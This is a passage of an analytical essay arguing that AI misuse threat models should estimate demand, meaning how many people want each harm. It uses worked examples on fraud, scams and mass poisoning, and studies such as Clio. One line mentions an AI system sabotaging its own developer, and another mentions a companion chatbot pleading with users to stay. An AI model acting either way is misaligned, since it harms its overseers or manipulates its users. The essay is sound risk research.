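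Together, these results suggest that by mid-2025 AI could give novices a good deal of knowledge but much less practical skill. They provide little evidence about the stronger models of late 2026. The participants also differed from typical attackers, who might be more determined, work in a team or have years to practise. A trained biologist who lacks only one piece of specialist knowledge could gain more from AI than a novice who has never worked in a laboratory.

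### Common crimes and rare ones

Many people are willing to commit fraud, so how much of it occurs depends largely on costs, defences and the chance of keeping the money. When AI makes attempts cheaper, losses can rise quickly, but banks also see millions of attempts and can learn from them. Banks can also undo some of the harm. British banks returned 61% of the money that customers lost in 2025 after criminals tricked them into making a payment.

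Few people want to carry out a biological attack, and few have the skill to do it. A successful attack is therefore very unlikely, but its probability could rise many times over if AI removed the shortage of skill. A fraud that already works half the time can at most become twice as reliable. Defenders against a biological attack would also have few earlier attacks to learn from, and deaths, unlike financial losses, cannot be reversed.

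A small number of would-be attackers is less reassuring when their lack of skill is what has protected everyone else. This does not mean that AI has already made a biological attack likely, and the laboratory trial is some evidence that it had not done so by mid-2025.

### Can capability create intent?

People are more likely to attempt something if they think it will work. Since demand includes only wants that people would act on, a tool that makes success look likely can increase both demand and the chance of success, in which case the two are no longer independent.

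Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote in a 1999 memo that al-Qaeda had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only when its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. The journalist Alan Cullison later found the memo on a computer in Kabul. Al-Qaeda already wanted to kill large numbers of people, but the warnings seem to have directed it towards these weapons.

In the earlier invented example of 100 would-be mass murderers, a chatbot's help raised the expected number of successful attacks from 0.01 to 0.5. If the better odds also persuaded another 100 people to try, the expected number would rise to 1. Capability would still account for most of the increase, but an analyst who assumed that demand was fixed would underestimate the expected number of successful attacks by half.

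People can also overestimate their ability. A chatbot that flatters a novice's plan might encourage an attempt that has no real chance, and the failure may bring the person to the attention of the police. More dangerously, a group that fails with one kind of weapon may go on to use another, as Aum Shinrikyo did.

The effect on intent is probably easier to produce for fraud, because stealing from strangers with bought software takes less commitment than planning a massacre, and a beginner can see other people making money from it. But neither the loss figures nor the reports of banned accounts show how many offenders are new to crime. Researchers could find out by asking convicted fraudsters when they started and what made them think they could succeed.

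## What demand would add to a threat model

A threat model that included demand would start with what people try to get from an AI system and then ask what stands in their way. The work could follow seven steps:

1. List what people want from the system, including harmless wants whose side effects hurt someone.
2. Estimate how many people want each thing, and how much time or money they would spend on it.
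3. Estimate how many of them have access, how often they succeed and how much harm each success does.
4. Multiply these estimates and find the limiting factor for each use.
5. Repeat the calculation for a more capable system, allowing for the people it would attract.
6. Decide whether to act on the want, the product's design, access or the capability.
7. Choose figures to watch that would reveal a mistaken estimate.

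Security analysts already commonly rate whether an attacker wants to do harm (intent), has the skill and resources to do it (capability), and will get the chance (opportunity). Demand would add the number of people who want something. A bank's security team may need to know only that one gang means to rob it, but a developer with a billion users needs to know how many of them want each kind of thing.

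### How analysts estimate misuse

Some threat models do include the number of attackers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack. In each model, the expected damage depends on the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success and the damage per success. For one model, nine security experts estimated how these factors would change if AI could complete increasingly hard hacking tasks, then discussed their disagreements and estimated again. The estimates for the other eight came from language models playing the part of experts.

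In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of 2025 increased the expected damage, and no single factor explained most of the increase. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about chances of success, perhaps partly because probabilities can't exceed 100% and quantities have no fixed upper limit. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, but leaving the number of attackers out of a model would only hide the uncertainty about it.

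*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the study of misuse into three stages. Testers ask whether a system can do something harmful (plausibility), how well it does so compared with other tools (performance), and whether people actually use it that way (observed use). At the last stage, they study what people do with the system, who those people are and how often they do it. For example, testers might worry about terrorists designing a new chemical, then find that terrorists ask for help with the timing and logistics of an attack.

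Guesses about intent are often wrong. Goldstein and Sastry recall that in the 1980s, US government analysts feared that public source code for encryption would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. Instead, criminals used encryption to hide from the police.

Evidence of how people use a system comes too late to guide its first release, and Goldstein and Sastry warn that it may not predict what people will do with a better system. Earlier evidence of demand, such as offers of money for a tool that doesn't exist yet, could partly make up for this.

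### What developers publish

The leading companies' safety frameworks describe attackers' skill and resources but not how many people would attempt an attack. Murray and colleagues object that a company measuring only capability can't tell how much its safeguards reduce the risk. The companies may have private estimates of demand, but outsiders can't check them.

Smaller developers publish even less. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined the descriptions of models on Hugging Face. Of 64,116 descriptions with a risk section, about 85% had nothing of substance in that section, mostly because the developer had not filled in the template. Malicious use made up 4% of the risks that developers named, compared with 22% of the harms in the AI Incident Database.

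Companies listed on US stock markets must also warn investors about significant risks. Allmendinger and colleagues compared these warnings with 1,901 incidents and found that in half of them, the company had not warned of that kind of risk either before the incident or in its next report. The warnings covered 67% of incidents in which a system failed or came under attack, but only 2% of those that damaged elections, the supply of news or the balance of power in society. The law requires companies to report what matters to investors, so a company can comply without reporting harm to other people.

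### Asking people what they want

Goldstein and Sastry suggest several ways to list possible misuses, including asking experts, studying past incidents and reading existing lists of risks. None of these methods starts with asking users what they want.

In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked 295 members of the American public to imagine uses for two fictional systems set five to ten years in the future. One was much like current chatbots and the other had expert knowledge. Each participant then chose one use and described the benefits and harms of developing it and of not developing it.

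The participants suggested about 1,000 applications for each system, and nearly a quarter of these involved automating everyday tasks. When they considered how people might misuse the application they had chosen, about 13% mentioned manipulation, 12% harm to mental health and 4% help for criminals. The figure for crime may be low because many participants had chosen medical or educational applications.

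These answers show what people expect from AI, which may differ from what they would do with it. Mun and colleagues did not ask whether participants would misuse a system themselves. Researchers could survey demand by asking people what they have already tried to get from a chatbot, whether they succeeded and what they would pay for it.

Researchers can study wants that people are ashamed of with a technique called randomised response. Each person privately tosses a coin, says yes if it lands heads and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell what a particular yes means, but researchers can still estimate how many people have the want. If 52% say yes, the coin accounts for 50 points and truthful answers for the other 2. Those 2 points come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 4% of people have the want. With 10,000 respondents, the margin of error is about 2 percentage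 points, which is precise enough to study a common want but not one that only one person in a million has.

### Counting what people request

Anthropic built a tool called Clio to study how people use Claude without anyone reading their conversations (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024). A language model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wanted done, leaving out private details. Clio converts each answer into a string of numbers, so that similar answers get similar numbers, and groups the answers whose numbers are close. It discards groups with too few users. Another model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, and a final check removes any that contain private information.

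Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. It put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations costs about $49. Analysts can also see what share of the conversations in each group Claude refused, so they could use Clio to measure unmet demand. Counting accounts would be better than counting conversations, because a few people can make most of the requests for something, as they did with fiction.

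In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups each use the tool, now called Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations. They looked at how people work with Claude, how they feel while using it and how much time it saves them. Anthropic gave them most of the categories that revealed misuse, but edited or withheld those that described how users got around its safeguards. Outside researchers could use the same arrangement to study demand for forbidden things.

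Researchers would have to word their questions carefully. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that the tool's summaries sometimes "assume the worst". If a researcher asks what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find a fault, however trivial, in every one. Anthropic recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable". It also discarded one set of results because it suspected that a badly phrased question had produced misleading categories.

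Even a well-worded question won't reveal what a user intends. Because the tool looks for patterns across many conversations, it would miss a single person planning an attack. It also covers only Claude, whose users may want different things from people who choose a less restricted chatbot.

### Privacy

Studying what users want can turn into monitoring individual users. When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it drops the minimum group size and can trace results to individual accounts, though only a few authorised staff may see those results. Anthropic used Clio this way to find and ban a network of automated accounts that was producing spam for search engines.

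The research version may not be fully private either. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) ran their own copy of Clio on invented medical conversations and recovered the patient's medical history in up to 65% of cases. Anthropic had asked privacy researchers at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the data released in its pilot, and they identified nobody in two weeks. Anthropic thinks an outsider could tamper with a study, but that it would be far too difficult to be worth the effort, partly because the outsider would not know when the study was running. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could have that information.

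Measuring demand requires only totals, so a company could publish only yearly figures for large groups of users. It could also use a system with a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one person's data can affect the results, and Annamalai and colleagues say such systems exist. But rare wants are harder to see in larger groups, so more private methods reveal less about the few people who might do the most damage.

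### Three uses ranked three ways

The following example uses invented numbers and counts attempts rather than people. To put deaths and financial losses on the same scale, it values each death at $10 million, so a poisoning that kills 200 people counts as $2 billion of harm.

| Use | Attempts people would make in a year | Share with access | Success rate | Harm per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
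| Forging receipts for expense claims | 200,000 | 50% | 80% | $100 |
| Investment scams | 10,000,000 | 20% | 0.1% | $25,000 |
| Mass poisoning | 20 | 50% | 0.01% | $2 billion |

Suppose a new model then raises success rates tenfold. The success rate for forged receipts can rise only from 80% to 100%, while the rate for scams rises to 1% and the rate for poisonings to 0.1%.

| Use | Rank by success rate alone | Expected yearly harm | Rank | Expected yearly harm with the new model | Rank |
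|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forging receipts | 1 | $8 million | 2 | $10 million | 3 |
| Investment scams | 2 | $50 million | 1 | $500 million | 1 |
| Mass poisoning | 3 | $2 million | 3 | $20 million | 2 |

The system is best at forging receipts, but once the other factors are included, scams rank first and forged receipts second. With the new model, scams still rank first, but poisoning overtakes forged receipts. Demand hasn't changed, but the success rate for forgery had almost no room to rise. If all three success rates could have risen tenfold, every harm would have grown tenfold and the order would have stayed the same.

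The safety frameworks start from severity, and no company ranks uses by success rate alone. Ranking by severity would put poisoning first, scams second and receipts last. With the new model, scams do more expected harm than poisoning, so ranking by expected harm would swap those two and leave receipts last.

If the number of attempts stays fixed, the new model does not change the limiting factor for any of the three uses. Access limits forged receipts and could still double, whereas their success rate could rise by only a quarter even before the new model. The success rate limits scams and poisonings, and even with the new model it could still rise a hundredfold for scams and a thousandfold for poisonings.

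### When the number of attackers is a guess

Nobody can measure how many people would attempt a mass poisoning. Instead of estimating the number, an analyst can ask how large it would have to be to change the decision. With the new model, each attempted poisoning adds $1 million of expected harm:

50% × 0.1% × $2 billion = $1 million

Poisoning would therefore match scams only if people made 500 attempts a year, and fall below forged receipts only if they made fewer than 10. An analyst who can't tell whether the number is 15 or 150 can still be confident about the ranking. Severity matters more to the ranking. If a successful poisoning killed 20,000 people instead of 200, the expected harm from 20 attempts would be $2 billion, four times that of scams.

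The same approach helps with demand that changes once a tool exists. If twice as many people cheated on their expenses because perfect forgeries were available, forged receipts would equal poisoning at $20 million. Scams would still rank first even if demand for them halved. Murray and colleagues account for this kind of change by letting the number of attackers vary with what AI can do. A developer could estimate a similar change before release, then check the estimate against the requests it receives in the first few weeks and again a year later.

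A ranking by expected harm could also draw attention away from catastrophes. The $20 million for poisoning is an average. In most years nothing would happen, but about once in a hundred years, 200 people would die. A government might reasonably pay more than $20 million a year to prevent that, because it can't undo the deaths. Dividing a whole safety budget in proportion to expected harm would therefore be a mistake. Developers could set aside money for the most severe dangers first and use the ranking to divide the rest.

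Harms that nobody wants, such as an AI system sabotaging its own developer, also need separate treatment, because multiplying by a demand close to zero would make them look negligible.

### Where to act and what to watch

The most effective place to act depends on the use. Employers could remove the reason for forging receipts by paying a fixed daily allowance. A company whose companion chatbot pleads with users to stay can change that design and still offer companionship.

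For scams, denying access may achieve little. If the developer of the new model blocks 90% of scam attempts, but 80% of the blocked attempts go ahead with an equally good rival, harm falls by 18%, from $500 million to $410 million. A check by banks that halves the scams' success rate would cut harm to $250 million, whichever chatbot the fraudsters used. For poisoning, restricting the capability makes more sense as long as no rival offers the same help, and controls on ingredients would work even if one did.

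The figures to watch should distinguish between the factors. A rise in scam complaints could mean more attempts or a higher success rate, whereas a rise in the average loss points to greater severity. The number of people who keep asking for something after a refusal is a sign of demand. The time it takes for downloadable models to match the best closed ones shows how long a restriction on access is likely to stay effective. Developers should write down their estimates before release, along with the results that would make them reconsider. A developer that expected 10 million scam attempts and then saw signs of 30 million would know that its estimate of demand was too low.

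### Scoring old forecasts

Researchers could use past forecasts to test whether considering demand improves accuracy. They could collect predictions about AI harms made before 2023 and note which ones considered who would want to do the harm and how many such people there were. A separate team would measure what happened, and the researchers would then compare the accuracy of the forecasts that considered demand with that of the forecasts that didn't.

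If a forecast gave a probability, researchers could score it by squaring the difference between that probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast would score 0.04 if the event happened and 0.64 if it didn't. Many early warnings gave no probabilities. For those that ranked harms, researchers could compare every pair of harms (45 pairs for ten harms) and check whether the forecast had ranked the more common one higher.

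*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) warned of threats to digital, physical and political security. In February 2019, a British workshop of people from universities, business, the police and government ranked AI-enabled crimes. They rated how feasible each crime was and how much criminals stood to gain from it, which is a rough guide to demand. They put fake audio and video first, which looks like a good prediction now that impersonation is the most common harm in Li and colleagues' incident count. But they also ranked driverless cars used as weapons among the greatest concerns, and that has not become a common crime. Sexual deepfakes had no category of their own, although they already made up most of the deepfakes online. Rating criminals' gain did not help with this harm, because the people making sexual deepfakes mostly weren't after money.

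Rao and colleagues came close to a test of this kind when they compared lists of risks with recorded incidents. Malicious use accounted for 22% of incidents in the database, 17% of the risks in researchers' lists and 4% of those in developers' lists. Misinformation accounted for 13% of incidents, 6% of researchers' risks and 10% of developers'. Rao and colleagues suggest that experts overlook these harms because they depend on human behaviour, which is hard to predict. That is a reason to study demand, but also to expect mistakes about it. The comparison doesn't test forecasting, since many of the incidents happened before the lists existed, and a risk can appear often in a list without its compilers expecting it to be common.

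A proper test would need better records of the harms that occurred. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the misuse of AI for scams, blackmail and intimate images is well documented, but systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited. Researchers should choose several measures before scoring any forecast, because a forecast of political deepfakes would score well against press reports and badly against a survey of victims.

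They should also include a simple rule for comparison, such as predicting that each AI harm will be as common as its equivalent was before AI. Fraud was common before chatbots and germ attacks were rare, so this rule would do quite well. If forecasts that considered demand did no better than this rule, considering demand would have added nothing to them.

Expectations for forecasts should be modest. Goldstein and Sastry cite a review of 400 long-term forecasts from 16 papers, most of which got fewer than half of their forecasts right. *Declare and Justify* (2024) points out that people who evaluate AI models could earn confidence in their predictions through a good track record, but that none has one yet.

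Old forecasts have another weakness as evidence, because the people who thought about demand may have been more careful forecasters in general. Researchers could avoid this problem by running an experiment on new forecasts. They could give two randomly chosen groups the same information about a coming model's capabilities, and give only one of them figures on searches, refused requests and offers of payment. A year later, they could see which group had better predicted the growth of fraud, sexual deepfakes and dependence on companion chatbots. The experiment could not show much about mass poisoning, because both groups would probably predict that none would happen that year, and they would probably be right.
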